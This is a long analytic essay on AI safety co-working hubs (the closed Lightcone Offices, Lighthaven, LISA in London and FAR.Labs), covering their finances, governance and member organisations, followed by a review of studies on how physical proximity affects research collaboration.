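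Pace's impression deserves more weight than the praise in an operator's brochure, because he had helped run the offices and had every reason to hope that they worked. But it was not based on a count, and the interviews had just shown him that he had missed some of the benefits. Nineteen months is also a short time for strangers to meet, come to trust each other and finish something. And in a community this small, many of the people with reasons to work together may have met before the offices opened. The offices would then have led to few new introductions, though sharing a space could still have helped old acquaintances work together.

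The remaining reasons concern the demands of running any office. Pace thought he needed to spend at least a fifth of his week there, and ideally half, to notice problems and see how the culture was changing. Lightcone also had the hotel to look after, and going back and forth broke the team's concentration. It is also hard to experiment with an office, because its users depend on it and mostly want the operator to stay out of their way. Pace would have preferred to meet the MATS fellows at a four-day workshop and then invest in the best few, instead of hosting all of them for two and a half months. His ideal was something like a continuous festival of workshops and retreats, perhaps with a small office for independent researchers.

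Habryka gave a reason to discount some of his own argument. His social world had become more professional and lost much of what he liked about it, and he knew that people in that position tend to find elaborate justifications for preferring the old ways.

### What readers objected to

Several readers could not see how an office might contribute to another FTX. Pace described a scenario in which a clever, charismatic person with terrible ethics gains good standing in the movement, gets into the office, recruits talented people who expect to do good, and uses them for something corrupt. One reader answered that Bankman-Fried had owed his standing to his money. Pace disagreed because Bankman-Fried had been around effective altruists for years and had persuaded respected ones to work with him. Pace thought the offices would have let him in if they had existed five years earlier.

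The scenario is plausible, but it applies equally to conferences, university societies and any other place where people trust friends of friends. An office adds daily contact, which could help a fraudster recruit but could also help colleagues notice something wrong. Nothing in the exchange shows which effect is stronger.

Pace had contrasted projects he distrusted, such as FTX, OpenAI and Anthropic, with ones he admired, such as MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. On the EA Forum, a philosopher who had been at Oxford in effective altruism's early days objected to this division. The philosopher argued that if warnings about AI had mainly made people want to build it, the rationalists who first gave those warnings were responsible for much of the damage, while effective altruism had saved many lives through donations to prevent malaria. Habryka would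 probably accept the point about rationalists, since he included his own work on LessWrong among the things that might have been harmful.

Another reader argued that Lightcone's influence had been large and good because making AI safe had turned out to be easier than Habryka feared. Others replied that an easier problem doesn't by itself show that Lightcone helped solve it. One of them supplied the missing step, arguing that Lightcone helped bring in and train researchers who experiment on existing models, and that if the problem is easy, their work advances safety more than it speeds up AI. The reader who made the original argument still agreed that closing the offices was right.

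### From a hotel to a campus

Lightcone completed its purchase of the Rose Garden Inn in early November 2022, days before FTX failed. A company owned by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety, lent Lightcone $20 million. The hotel cost $16.5 million, and the other $3.5 million went towards renovation.

The building had mould and water damage. Habryka later estimated that the whole renovation cost $7–8 million, which seems to include $1.2 million for a neighbouring property. About $3 million came from donors, mainly Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn does much of his giving.

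Pace said Lightcone wanted to own a place so that it could cover the walls in whiteboards without asking permission and turn a four-person office into a four-person bedroom in a day or so. One landlord had been unable to provide a working lift for the first two months of a lease, and another building's lighting rules had prevented a dark room for naps. Separate buildings also let a retreat and an ordinary working day happen at the same time.

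In 2023 Habryka estimated that the property would cost about $1.15 million a year, against $1.2 million for two floors of WeWork with less space. Another person who had looked at offices in Berkeley objected that WeWork was the wrong comparison, because 20,000 square feet on an ordinary lease would cost $780,000 to $900,000. Habryka's estimate also assumed that the property would appreciate by 5 per cent a year, enough to offset the interest on the loan. That may be fair as a calculation of wealth, but a charity cannot pay interest with unrealised gains, and cash later became the problem.

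After the renovation, Lightcone opened the property as Lighthaven, a campus of seven buildings. The announcement, *the lighthaven campus is open for bookings*, gave a typical price of $100 to $250 per person per day for retreats and conferences. Lightcone charged less for projects it thought were good for the world, but it rented to many kinds of customers to cover its costs.

The timing puzzled a reader who returned to *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* later. Lightcone had called its offices possibly harmful in early 2023, and by early 2025 it was putting much of its effort into what looked like a more luxurious version of the same thing. Habryka answered that three things had changed:

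- Lighthaven charges for most of what it provides, which he said makes relations with users less strange and less sycophantic.
- It mainly hosts programmes. Only about 10 to 20 people are permanent residents, including Lightcone's own team, and he feels good about supporting all of them.
- It chooses more carefully whom it supports over the long term, while its large events bring in people from neighbouring communities. He considers it much less insular than the offices.

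Lightcone had never concluded that meeting in person was unimportant. In 2023 Habryka still called it essential, especially for mentoring.

| | Lightcone Offices | Lighthaven |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Rented WeWork floors | Seven buildings, bought with a loan |
| People with ongoing access | About 100 | 10–20, including staff |
| Main use | Daily office work | Conferences, retreats and residential programmes |
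| Annual cost | About $1.4 million | About $3.6 million (2025) |
| Income from users | None | About $3.2 million (2025) |

The change deals with some of the original complaints better than others. Supporting 15 people instead of 100 makes it easier to know what they are doing and to endorse it. Charging removes the free resources that Pace thought were attracting careerists. But Lightcone solved many of the problems by giving up the large shared office, and a place with so few permanent users has largely stopped being a hub.

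Selling to the public also brings guests whom some supporters dislike. Mikhail Samin, who has urged donors not to fund Lightcone, complained that Lighthaven had hosted an event at which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke. The event may show that Lighthaven is succeeding at being less insular, but someone who thinks OpenAI endangers the world would see it as the indiscriminate help that Habryka had wanted to stop giving.

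### Whether Lighthaven pays its way

In 2023 Lightcone expected to earn about $1 million a year from renting out the campus. By 2025 the campus was taking in $3.2 million. It cost $3.6 million to run, including $1 million in interest, so donors had to cover about $400,000. That is less than a third of what the old offices cost donors each year, though it excludes what they had already spent on the renovation.

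Other estimates of the shortfall differ. *Lighthaven DC* (2026), a study of whether a similar campus could work in Washington, gives revenue of $3.25 million and an operating profit of about $850,000, which is $150,000 less than the interest. This profit is higher than the earlier estimate by close to the $300,000 or so that Lighthaven pays in property tax, so it may leave the tax out. Lightcone has applied for an exemption and would get the money back if it succeeds. Lightcone Infrastructure's donation page puts the support at around $500,000 for a year with more than 35 programmes and large events.

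Customers booked Lighthaven for 41 of the 52 weekends over one year. LessOnline, Lightcone's own festival for bloggers, brought more than 600 people to the campus in 2025 and made a profit of $50,000 to $100,000.

Charging has also given Lightcone a way to estimate how much users value Lighthaven, which it lacked when the offices were free. When it negotiated with organisations it already knew, it asked each for the highest price at which Lighthaven would still be as good as their next best option. It then charged the midpoint between that price and the expected cost of hosting the event. For example, if an organiser valued a booking at $20,000 and it cost $10,000 to host, they would pay $15,000.

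On average, organisers valued their events at about twice the cost of hosting them, as in this example. The $20,000 value is then 1.33 times the $15,000 price. Applying that ratio to all of the roughly $3.1 million Lightcone expected from events in 2025 gives a value of about $4.1 million, more than the $3.6 million the campus cost.

The question put to organisers is a good one because they pay according to what they say they would do without Lighthaven. This gives them a reason to answer low, and many raised their estimates after the event. But the ratio comes from organisations with existing ties to Lightcone, and other customers may value the place less. The sum also measures what the venue is worth to the people who book it, not whether their events do any good for the world, which is the question that troubled Habryka in 2023.

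The weak point is the debt, an interest-only loan on which Lightcone can pay $1 million a year and still owe the full $20 million. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024), Lightcone asked for about $3 million to keep LessWrong and Lighthaven running for a year, partly because it had two interest payments to make. It had raised just over $2 million by the end of the appeal, and it made one of the payments late, in 2025.

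Lightcone also has fewer large donors than Constellation. Good Ventures stopped funding the broad area Lightcone works in, and Open Philanthropy never reached a decision on further support. FTX, another funder, collapsed, and its estate sued to recover money FTX had given Lightcone. Tallinn helped pay for the settlement. In return, he expects to give Lightcone only half of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends until the withheld half totals $1.29 million.

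Habryka asked donors for $2 million to keep Lightcone running as before in 2026. If he raised less than $1.4 million, he expected to close Lightcone and start selling the campus. The campus was still operating in June 2026, when *Lighthaven DC* was published.

Lighthaven's income may be hard to maintain. MATS had booked the campus for five months of 2025 and paid about $1.2 million, more than a third of the year's revenue, but was moving to a space of its own. Habryka thought the move would help in the long run, because MATS paid less per day than nearly every other customer, but he did not expect to replace all of its bookings within 2026. *Lighthaven DC* reports projected revenue of $3.5 million for 2026, which should cover the interest, but also sparse bookings for the autumn.

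## LISA and FAR.Labs as first homes for new organisations

By December 2023, FAR.Labs housed FAR AI, AI Impacts and MATS, all of which had worked at the Lightcone Offices, according to *What's New at FAR.AI*. Much of the Lightcone community was therefore sharing an office again within nine months of the closure. Lightcone had been free but FAR.Labs charged its members dues, which is decent evidence that they valued a shared office enough to pay for it.

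LISA also grew out of an earlier office. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming (pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate), advertised early jobs in a building it shared with a London hub that had once been MATS's office. Two of LISA's founders, Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, direct MATS, and two others, Mike Brozowski and Joe Murray, had worked on its London operations.

### What a small organisation gets

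A group of five researchers may have a grant that runs out before an ordinary office lease would. LISA rents by the day, week or month. A hot desk, meaning whichever desk is free, costs £30 a day or £450 a month. Dedicated space costs £648 a month, apparently per person, and lunch and dinner every weekday cost another £340. A team of five with its own space and all its meals would therefore pay

5 × (£648 + £340) = £4,940 a month,

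or about £59,000 a year, including tax. LISA may charge less if the full price would stop someone doing good research.

The team also avoids running an office. In 2025 FAR AI advertised for a *Co-working Space Manager* to order food, control access to the building, manage cleaners and look after visitors, at a salary of $90,000 to $125,000. Split among 40 users, that is about $2,250 to $3,125 each. A team of five would not hire a manager, so one of its founders would do this work in time meant for research or fundraising. Apollo, Leap Labs (a start-up that studies how models work inside) and BlueDot Impact (which runs courses on AI safety) all told LISA that it had spared them such chores.

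Legal help is patchier. LISA offered immigration support early on, but Fox and colleagues only planned for it to provide fiscal sponsorship and act as employer of record, legally employing other organisations' staff on their behalf. When LISA described its work in early 2025, it called the shared office its primary project and mentioned neither of these planned services. Apollo had a fiscal sponsor until 2026 and offered to sponsor its own staff's visas, so it did not depend on LISA for fiscal sponsorship or immigration support.

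FAR AI planned to train its members in how to build and run a team. It had also set up a computing cluster that partner organisations could use. Constellation's incubator offers similar help.

A hub may help a small organisation most with hiring. One bad hire in a team of five is a fifth of the staff, and employers learn less from an interview than from weeks of seeing someone at work. Leap Labs' first full-time researcher was a graduate of ARENA, a training course in the engineering skills that alignment research needs. Jessica Rumbelow, who leads Leap Labs, first met the researcher in the office. Other ARENA participants went to Apollo, and one MATS scholar took a job with a LISA member organisation.

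These hires depended on having employers and training programmes in the same building, since an office with only employers would have had few candidates for Rumbelow. But ARENA's graduates were looking for this kind of work anyway, so without the office, Leap Labs might have found the same person through ARENA's organisers a few weeks later.

LISA has also drawn the well-known speakers its founders hoped for. LISA listed more than 120 guests for a talk by the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism. Henry Sleight of MATS valued the audience as much as the speakers, because LISA's members asked good questions when MATS scholars presented their work.

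Some of the help comes from people outside research. A British civil servant working with BlueDot regularly used the office and could ask researchers there questions. When BlueDot needed extra people at the last minute to lead workshops with the government, it found them through LISA. Rumbelow added that members often introduce one another to people in government and at other labs. A new organisation would otherwise need years to build these contacts, though one well-connected adviser might also supply many of them.

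### LISA's moves, money and leadership

LISA moved from Moorgate to Whitechapel and then to Shoreditch, just north of the City, according to BlueDot Impact's invitation *BlueDot Leaving Party*. The founders wanted more room for growing member organisations. Fox and colleagues explained the choice of area in a reply to a reader. It is close to the technology offices at King's Cross and to trains for Cambridge and mainland Europe, and they expected many members to come only once or twice a week or to visit briefly from abroad.

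By early 2025, LISA's residents included Apollo, BlueDot, and individual researchers from more than 50 other organisations and universities. Six training programmes used the building, including ARENA, LASR Labs and Pivotal Research. LISA operated with five full-time staff.

When the founders first looked for long-term money, LISA gave donors three budgets to choose from:

| Budget | What it would pay for | Cost a year |
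|---|---|---|
| Basic | LISA's staff and a minimal office for 120 researchers | $1.22 million |
| Core | The same, plus subsidised space for individuals and new organisations | $2.28 million |
| Core and fellowships | The same, plus ten research fellows at about $100,000 each | $3.74 million |

The basic budget works out at about $10,000, or £8,000, per researcher. Fees could cover most of that but probably not all. After value-added tax at 20 per cent, LISA keeps £540 of the £648 it charges for dedicated space, which is £6,480 a year. If it let all 120 places at the full price, it would take in

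120 × £6,480 ≈ £778,000,

about four-fifths of the basic budget of £961,000. The budget is older than the price list and predates the move to Shoreditch, so the real gap may differ. But no hub fills every desk, and LISA gives discounts to the people who most need them, so it was always likely to need grants.

Open Philanthropy has been LISA's main known donor. It and Lightspeed Grants paid for LISA's first six months. Open Philanthropy made one grant of $237,000, apparently in November 2023. Its *London Initiative for Safe AI General Support* lists a grant of £563,600, which seems to be the July 2024 award. It also gave £640,000 over two years for the co-working space. The largest award was £1,268,000 in March 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025).

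The four grants total about $3.4 million, or nearly three years of the basic budget, which suggests that donors funded something like the basic or core version. The fellowships, which would have made LISA a funder of research as well as a provider of office space, do not appear in its later account of its work.

LISA's leadership changed as it became a charity. Brozowski, Smith and James Fox left the company's board in July 2024, according to Endole, a database of British companies, and LISA registered as a charity six months later. Brozowski and Fox still ran it day to day as directors of operations and research. In February 2025 LISA advertised for its first chief executive, who would take charge of fundraising and admissions and report to the trustees.

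The Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD* lists six trustees in 2026, including one who joined that March. Charles Ciumei, a barrister, chairs the board. The other trustees include Kidd, who heads a programme that is a major customer of LISA, and Adam Gleave, the chief executive of FAR AI, which runs another hub. Kidd and Gleave know the work well, but their presence may also lead the hubs in both cities to be run on the same ideas.

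LISA also has some competition now. In 2025, GovAI, which studies how governments and companies should manage AI, experimented with offering co-working space in a new London office (GovAI, 2025). A second office gives small groups a choice, and comparing the two might one day be useful if both keep records of who works there.

### FAR.Labs and its landlord

FAR AI spent the first six months after opening FAR.Labs on furniture, food and equipment. In its first open call for members, it hoped to add one to three organisations and a few individuals, for a total of 40 to 50 people. It gave priority to organisations. Applicants had to be working on AI safety or a related area, which could include advocacy or fundraising.

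Membership had reached about 40 by December 2023, and in September 2025 FAR AI still reported "over 40" users. The hub quickly reached the low end of its target range and apparently stayed near it.

FAR AI itself grew from 12 full-time staff at the end of 2023 to more than 30 by September 2025. If all of them worked at FAR.Labs and FAR AI counted them among the users, outsiders held about 28 places at the end of 2023 and perhaps a dozen in September 2025. This is only a rough bound, because some staff may work elsewhere. Still, an operator with a growing research team can use any desk that falls vacant, so a hub can gradually become its operator's own office without anyone deciding that it should.

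FAR.Labs's finances were simpler than LISA's. Members' dues were meant to cover the office's everyday costs, while grants paid for visitors, workshops and other programmes. In autumn 2023 it was breaking even or making a slight loss. Good Ventures lists a $280,000 grant for FAR.Labs. FAR AI still sets fees for longer stays to cover its costs, according to *Programs*, and serves lunch and dinner daily.

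Since then, FAR AI has also started making grants, with $12 million from Coefficient Giving. The four current grants it describes went to university researchers, not to start-ups in its building. A new organisation at FAR.Labs therefore mainly gets a good office and interesting neighbours.

### Three organisations that outgrew their desks

Apollo Research started in 2023 and was one of LISA's first users. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, credited the hub with useful conversations over meals and several research collaborations. Apollo was still advertising jobs in a building it shared with LISA after the hub took its present name, according to its job listing *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*.

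In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company committed to a public purpose. It gave growing demand for its research and testing as one reason, and set up a team to sell safety products. That year it had about 35 people in London and elsewhere in Europe and was starting an office in San Francisco, according to Apollo Research's *People Ops, Associate/Senior Associate (Expression of Interest)*. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) reports that it was hiring for its monitoring team in London and San Francisco by May.

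Apollo had 35 staff in Europe alone, more people than the whole of FAR.Labs had when that hub first invited applications. Dedicated space and meals for all 35 would cost about £415,000 a year at LISA's list prices. An organisation that size can afford its own lease and office manager. Apollo also has more to protect because it works closely with several leading AI companies, and it has been hiring security staff. A shared building is harder to secure because other people's visitors come and go. Apollo still stayed nearby for a long time, which suggests that it valued having the other organisations around, or at least that moving was not worth the trouble.

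How much LISA contributed to Apollo's growth is unclear. Apollo has run evaluations for all the major AI companies, which want outside testing and would have wanted it from Apollo wherever in London its office was. LISA most likely helped early on, when Apollo needed engineers quickly and could meet ARENA's participants over lunch.

BlueDot arrived at LISA with what it called a handful of people. It stayed for about three years and moved with LISA twice, which suggests it was satisfied there. Most of its staff then left to open an office in San Francisco. The parting seems to have been friendly, since BlueDot held its leaving party at LISA.

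One successful LISA member has moved most of its staff to San Francisco, and another has opened a second office there. Both moves complicate the founders' case for London as an alternative to California, and LISA may be better at helping organisations start in London than at keeping them there.

MATS has used more hubs than any other organisation. It worked from the Lightcone Offices, then FAR.Labs, then Lighthaven for some months. Fellows who had finished the main programme did its extension programme at LISA. A seasonal programme needs many desks for a few months and none for the rest of the year, so renting from hubs makes sense. Once the programme runs for most of the year, a permanent office becomes cheaper, and MATS has been moving to one.

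None of the three said they left or expanded elsewhere because they were unhappy with a hub. For a hub that wants to help new organisations, such departures are a success. They also cause difficulties, because a large tenant pays a good share of the fees and its staff are among the people newcomers hope to meet. BlueDot had also helped to run hackathons at LISA. Five new groups of three people would fill its desks but would not bring the same experience.

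### Who pays and who decides

| | LISA | FAR.Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | A charity set up to run the hub | A research organisation that also works there |
| Who pays | Members' fees, with known grants of about $3.4 million | Members' dues for the office, grants for programmes |
| Who admits members | At first two directors and the heads of member organisations | FAR AI |
| Programmes | Mostly run by other organisations | Mostly seminars and workshops run by FAR AI |

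LISA's known grants total about 12 times the grant to FAR.Labs. LISA had room for three times as many people, so its grants were about four times as large per place. Part of that difference may come from how staff costs are accounted for. In 2023 three people at FAR AI supported its research, ran the hub and organised its events, and general donations to FAR AI could pay for them. LISA has to raise money for its staff separately.

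The two hubs differ more in how they admit organisations. LISA at first gave member organisations a formal say in admissions through its advisory board, which included Hobbhahn, Rumbelow and Callum McDougall of ARENA. The board judged applicants on research ability, fit with LISA's mission and "cultural fit". Members who will share an office with newcomers have good reason to choose carefully, but they also have reason to prefer applicants they might want to hire and to be wary of rivals for the same grants. FAR AI does not have to consult its tenants, but it also competes with some of them for staff and donations.

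Members have less security than ordinary tenants. LISA's *Membership overview* reserves the right to withdraw membership at LISA's complete discretion, including from individual employees of a member organisation. An operator needs some such power to remove a person who makes the place unbearable, as Lightcone did. But if one person at a three-person start-up lost access, the start-up could have to find another office for everyone.

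LISA is also more dependent on programmes. Every few months, ARENA, LASR Labs and the others bring in a new group of people who fill desks, attend talks and apply for jobs at the resident organisations. LISA markets the building to such programmes and offers their participants its talks and weekly breakfast. FAR.Labs has a weekly seminar and some larger events, but its membership is steadier. An organisation that wants to recruit would probably do better at LISA, while one that already has its team and wants quiet might prefer FAR.Labs.

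### The testimonials and the missing comparison

Four of the five organisations' testimonials for LISA came from members of its advisory board (Hobbhahn, Rumbelow, McDougall and Sleight). All four had also helped write the announcement of LISA's founding, and LISA used the testimonials in an appeal for up to $3.7 million a year. Gleave, a visitor who praised LISA, later joined its board. He may have joined because he was impressed, but he is no longer an outsider. LISA published no comments from anyone who had left or decided against joining.

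The parts that name an event are more useful than the general praise. Someone could check Rumbelow's first hire, for example, by asking two people. To Sleight's knowledge, several of the MATS scholars who found collaborators at LISA had not worked closely with them before. Naming their joint projects would have let readers see whether the projects led to anything.

LISA's list of papers is weaker evidence than it looks. LISA named five whose authors mainly worked in its offices, including *The Reversal Curse*, on why a model that learns "A is B" may fail to learn "B is A". All five appeared in September or early October 2023. LISA opened that September, so the researchers must have done nearly all the work before then. Some may have done it in the old MATS office, which would support the case for shared offices but would not show that LISA added anything. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who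 mentored two authors of another paper on the list, told LISA he was glad it had existed to host them, but he did not suggest that the paper depended on it.

The evidence lacks a comparison group of similar organisations that started elsewhere. The best candidates are organisations with similar funding that applied to LISA or FAR.Labs at about the same time as those that joined, but either did not get in or took an ordinary office. An analyst could then compare how many in each group survived, how fast they grew and how long they took to fill a job.

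Even with perfect records, the number of organisations to compare would be small. Suppose that 8 of 10 organisations in a hub survive for three years, against 6 of 10 outside it. If the hub made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about 31 per cent of the time. Random assignment would remove the selection effect but not the problem of small numbers. Researchers have studied start-ups that were given office space at random, but they did not study AI safety groups.

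Hires would be easier to study because there are many more of them. An organisation could record where it first met each new employee, how long the search took and whether they stayed a year. If a hub's member organisations found a third of their staff in the building, and those people stayed longer than the rest, there would be a strong case for the hub as a source of recruits. Comparing hires within each organisation would also avoid much of the difficulty of comparing Apollo with a less talented start-up.

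Both operators already have reasons to collect such data. LISA's founders promised to evaluate residents' impact routinely, and LISA made impact analyses part of its chief executive's job. FAR AI asked its space manager to track how people used the office and how satisfied they were. Adding a question about where each member's latest recruit came from would take them almost no extra work.

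## Distance and collaboration: what observational studies find

AI safety hubs house too few organisations for a good statistical comparison, but studies of distance can compare pairs of people, and a university with 1,000 researchers has 499,500 possible pairs. The studies below relate distance to conversation, co-authorship and influence. They come from engineering laboratories and universities, not from AI safety, so applying their findings to a hub takes some care.

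### The Allen curve

In the 1970s Thomas Allen, a professor at MIT, compared the distance between two engineers' workplaces with the probability that they talked about technical matters at least once a week. The resulting graph, now called the Allen curve, shows that this probability fell steeply over the first tens of metres. By about 50 metres, weekly contact was rare.

Allen, Tomlin and Hauptman (2008), in *Combining organisational and physical location to manage knowledge dissemination*, describe the decline as an inverse square, which means that doubling the distance divides the probability by four. Suppose that two engineers 10 metres apart have a 20 per cent chance of talking in a given week. At 20 metres the chance is 5 per cent, at 30 metres about 2 per cent, and at 50 metres under 1 per cent. (The rule has to break down at very short range, since at two metres it would give a probability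 of 500 per cent.)

Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare plot the weekly probability of a technical conversation between two engineers against the distance between them, with separate curves for pairs in the same department and in different ones. The scale stops at 40 per cent, so even close neighbours usually went a week without such a conversation. The probability also falls as departments grow, presumably because nobody can keep up with 50 colleagues every week. Doubling a hub's membership therefore probably does not double the number of people each member talks to.

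Allen and colleagues add that even people who sit very close together are unlikely to communicate unless they have some other connection. Members of an AI safety hub share a subject, which gives them more to talk about than strangers in an ordinary co-working office. But Allen counted conversations, which may not lead to anything.

### Where people walk

Measuring the distance between two desks leaves out how people move around a building. Two researchers may sit 10 metres apart and use different staircases, or sit at opposite ends of a corridor and meet at the lift every day.

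In *Shared Paths to the Lab*, Kabo compared two biomedical research buildings, one compact and one long and thin. In both, researchers collaborated more when their walking routes overlapped more. The distance between researchers mattered only in the long building.

*Proximity effects on the dynamics and outcomes of scientific collaborations*, a related study of two research buildings, measures overlap by mapping the shortest routes between each person's office, laboratory and nearest lift, stairs and toilets, then calculating how much of those routes two people share. It identifies collaborations from grant applications and the paperwork for research on people and animals, which include projects that never produced a paper. People whose routes overlapped more were more likely to start working together, and their joint grant applications were more likely to be funded.

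The University Record's *Sharing space*, an account of this research from the University of Michigan, reports that among people whose offices were equally far apart, each extra 100 feet (30 metres) of overlap went with 20 per cent more collaborations and 21 to 30 per cent more grant funding. If collaboration is rare, the absolute increase is small. For example, if 5 in 100 pairs would otherwise have worked together, a 20 per cent increase makes it 6.

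Shareable's *Space Invaders* describes another Michigan study, which surveyed 172 faculty and research staff in three buildings and combined their answers with administrative data. The Institute for Social Research's *Levenstein and colleagues find office proximity promotes research collaboration* reports that researchers in the same building were 33 per cent more likely to form new collaborations than those in different places, and researchers on the same floor were 57 per cent more likely.

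Jason Owen-Smith, who worked on the walking-path research, writes in his review *Workplace Design, Collaboration, and Discovery* that no single study credibly establishes a link from workplace design to scientific discovery. He sees very little hope of general laws, because so much depends on the field and the organisation.

### Co-authors at Harvard and MIT

In *Does Collocation Inform the Impact of Collaboration?*, Lee, Brownstein and colleagues (2010) asked whether people who work close together write better papers. They took about 35,000 biomedical papers from 1999 to 2003 with at least one Harvard author, located the authors' offices, and compared the distance between co-authors with the number of citations each paper received.

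Papers had more citations on average when their first and last authors worked closer together. In biomedicine, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last usually runs the laboratory. The distance between middle authors had no obvious relationship to citations. Across 87 buildings, those where a larger share of papers had both the first and last author in the building tended to have more citations, with a rank correlation of 0.50 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

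Lee and colleagues themselves suggest a rival explanation, that scientists may keep their most promising projects within their own laboratory. If so, the papers would have done well wherever the authors sat. The study separates small teams from large ones, because papers with many authors get more citations, but it does not adjust for the authors' earlier success. It also covers only people who already wrote together, so it cannot show whether proximity leads people to start collaborating.

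At MIT, Claudel, Massaro and colleagues (2017), in *An exploration of collaborative scientific production at MIT through spatial organization*, looked at that earlier step. They analysed 40,358 papers and 2,350 patents by the university's faculty from 2004 to 2014. The frequency of collaboration followed the curve

f(x) = a·e^(−bx),

where x is the distance between two people, a is the level at zero distance and b sets how quickly it falls. Each extra metre cuts the frequency by the same proportion. The curve fitted the data almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98 for papers and 0.99 for patents. That means the average declines very smoothly with distance, though one still could not use the curve to predict which two professors will write together.

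Collaboration might decline with distance only because universities usually house members of the same department near each other. The decline remained when Claudel and colleagues looked only at collaborators from different departments. Grouping by subject could still explain it, however, because related departments may also be near each other.

The building most like an AI safety hub was MIT's Koch Institute, which brings together cancer researchers from several disciplines. About 32 per cent of its publications had authors from elsewhere in the MIT faculty or from the same building, compared with 16 per cent for MIT as a whole. But the institute began with a $100 million grant, which also paid for research partnerships, and its building has specialised equipment, so the funding may have contributed as much to collaboration as working close together did.

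### How much of the effect is sorting

People who want to work together often ask to sit together. *Spatial proximity matters* (Salazar Miranda and Claudel, 2021) gives the best estimate of how many more papers two people write together when they share a building. It followed 961 MIT researchers (449,055 pairs) from 2005 to 2015.

| What the estimate adjusts for | Extra joint papers per 100 pairs a year |
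|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.77 |
| Each pair's usual rate of collaboration | 0.79 |
| The same, plus joint papers in the previous year | 0.38 |

The second row compares each pair's years in the same building with their years in different buildings. This controls for anything permanent about the pair, such as a common interest or an old friendship, and it shrinks the effect by more than half. That suggests people who would collaborate anyway tend to end up in the same building.

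The third row is only the immediate effect. Joint work in one year makes joint work in the next more likely, so the effect builds up over time to

0.382 ÷ (1 − 0.348) ≈ 0.59 papers per 100 pairs a year,

which is a third of the raw difference. This may be too low. When Salazar Miranda and Claudel tracked the pairs that MIT's renovations and new buildings had brought together, the gain was 1.85 papers per 100 pairs five years after the move. The two methods give different weights to different moves.

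These adjustments may not remove all sorting. Two people who have just agreed to start a project may ask for nearby offices before they have published anything together, and their first paper would then look like a result of working near each other.

Taking the cautious figure of 0.59, a member of a 40-person hub has 39 colleagues and could expect

39 × 0.59 ÷ 100 ≈ 0.23

extra joint papers a year, or one about every four years. In a hub of 200 people the same sum gives 1.2 a year, but Allen's results for large departments suggest that the effect on each pair would shrink as the hub grew. A paper with three colleagues also counts three times in this sum. On the other hand, the MIT researchers who did not share a building still shared a campus. A hub may make more difference to someone who would otherwise work in another city.

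### Whether neighbours influence each other

Colleagues can also influence one another's research without coauthoring anything. In *Being together in place as a catalyst for scientific advance* (2023), Duede, Teplitskiy and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published papers in 2015 across 15 fields. They picked two references from each paper and asked its author to rate how much each had influenced the research, from 1 (the paper would have been much the same without it) to 5 (it motivated the entire project). The 12,309 ratings averaged 2.48.

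Duede and colleagues asked each author about two references and compared that author's ratings with each other, so authors who gave higher scores in general did not skew the results. A reference from the author's own institution scored 0.76 points higher, one from the same city 0.60 higher and one from the same country 0.26 higher.

Duede and colleagues conclude that sharing an institution matters most. But the estimates for institution and city each have a margin of error of more than a quarter of a point, so the data do not clearly show that sharing an institution matters more than sharing a city. Only 2 per cent of the ratings, about 250, involved a shared institution. Someone who already lives in Berkeley or London might therefore gain little from joining a hub.

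Their most striking number is less solid. They report that sharing an institution multiplies the odds of a higher influence score by 14.7. In the preprint, Duede, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) had put it at 8.6. Both figures describe two papers whose texts have a similarity of zero, and the effect shrinks as papers become more alike. If the average similarity is 0.82, as the summary statistics suggest, the published model gives

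e^(2.686 − 2.132 × 0.82) ≈ 2.6

for an average pair, and the preprint's model gives about 3.4. An effect of this size is still substantial and much more believable.

A shared department raised the score by only 0.24, and Duede and colleagues suggest that close colleagues know too much of the same material to surprise each other. But 15 per cent of the ratings involved a "shared department", far more than involved a shared institution, and these pairs were hardly closer geographically than other pairs. Many of them may be people in, for example, economics departments at different universities, in which case the result is weak evidence about colleagues who work near each other.

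The study is more useful on how influence travels. Authors had found 64 per cent of the references through a database search, and they knew an author of the cited paper personally in only 14 per cent of cases. But knowing the author made a higher influence score much more likely, multiplying the odds by 2.2. Once the analysis took account of how people had found a paper, sharing an institution had no clear effect of its own. If acquaintance is what counts, a visitor who spends three months at a hub may keep much of the benefit after going home. (People may also be generous when they rate a friend's work, and the survey could not ask about papers that authors had read but not cited.)

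At MIT, sharing a building led to more joint papers when two people worked in the same field, but in the survey, colleagues had more influence when their work was less alike. A hub for AI safety researchers may therefore be better at producing co-authors than at exposing them to unfamiliar ideas.

### The fading advantage of elite departments

*Are elite universities losing their competitive edge?* (Kim, Morse and Zingales, 2009) provides the best evidence against the value of proximity. Kim and colleagues collected the career histories of economists and finance scholars who had worked at any of 25 leading North American universities between 1970 and 2001. An earlier version of the paper covered 3,262 people, according to Times Higher Education. Many of the scholars changed jobs, so Kim and colleagues could separate a department's effect on productivity from its members' own productivity.

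In the 1970s, an economist who moved to a top-five department could expect to publish 1.68 more pages a year, adjusted for journal quality and number of authors. This was a gain of 60 per cent on the average of 2.79 pages. By the 1990s the gain had almost disappeared. Of the 25 economics departments studied, 17 clearly raised their members' productivity in the 1970s. In the 1990s only two did, and nine lowered it.

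Selection could produce a false result here too, for example if people moved to a less prestigious department when they were ready to slow down. Kim and colleagues' conclusions held when they checked for several such patterns and when they used the distance from a person's old college to help predict where that person would work.

"Are Elite Universities Losing Their Competitive Edge?" finds that productive colleagues made the people around them more productive in the 1970s, but no longer did so in the 1990s. The share of elite scholars' co-authored papers that included someone from a less prestigious university rose from about 32 per cent to 61 per cent by 2004. The paper suggests that the cause was cheaper communication, above all the internet. The timing fits, though many other things changed over those 30 years.

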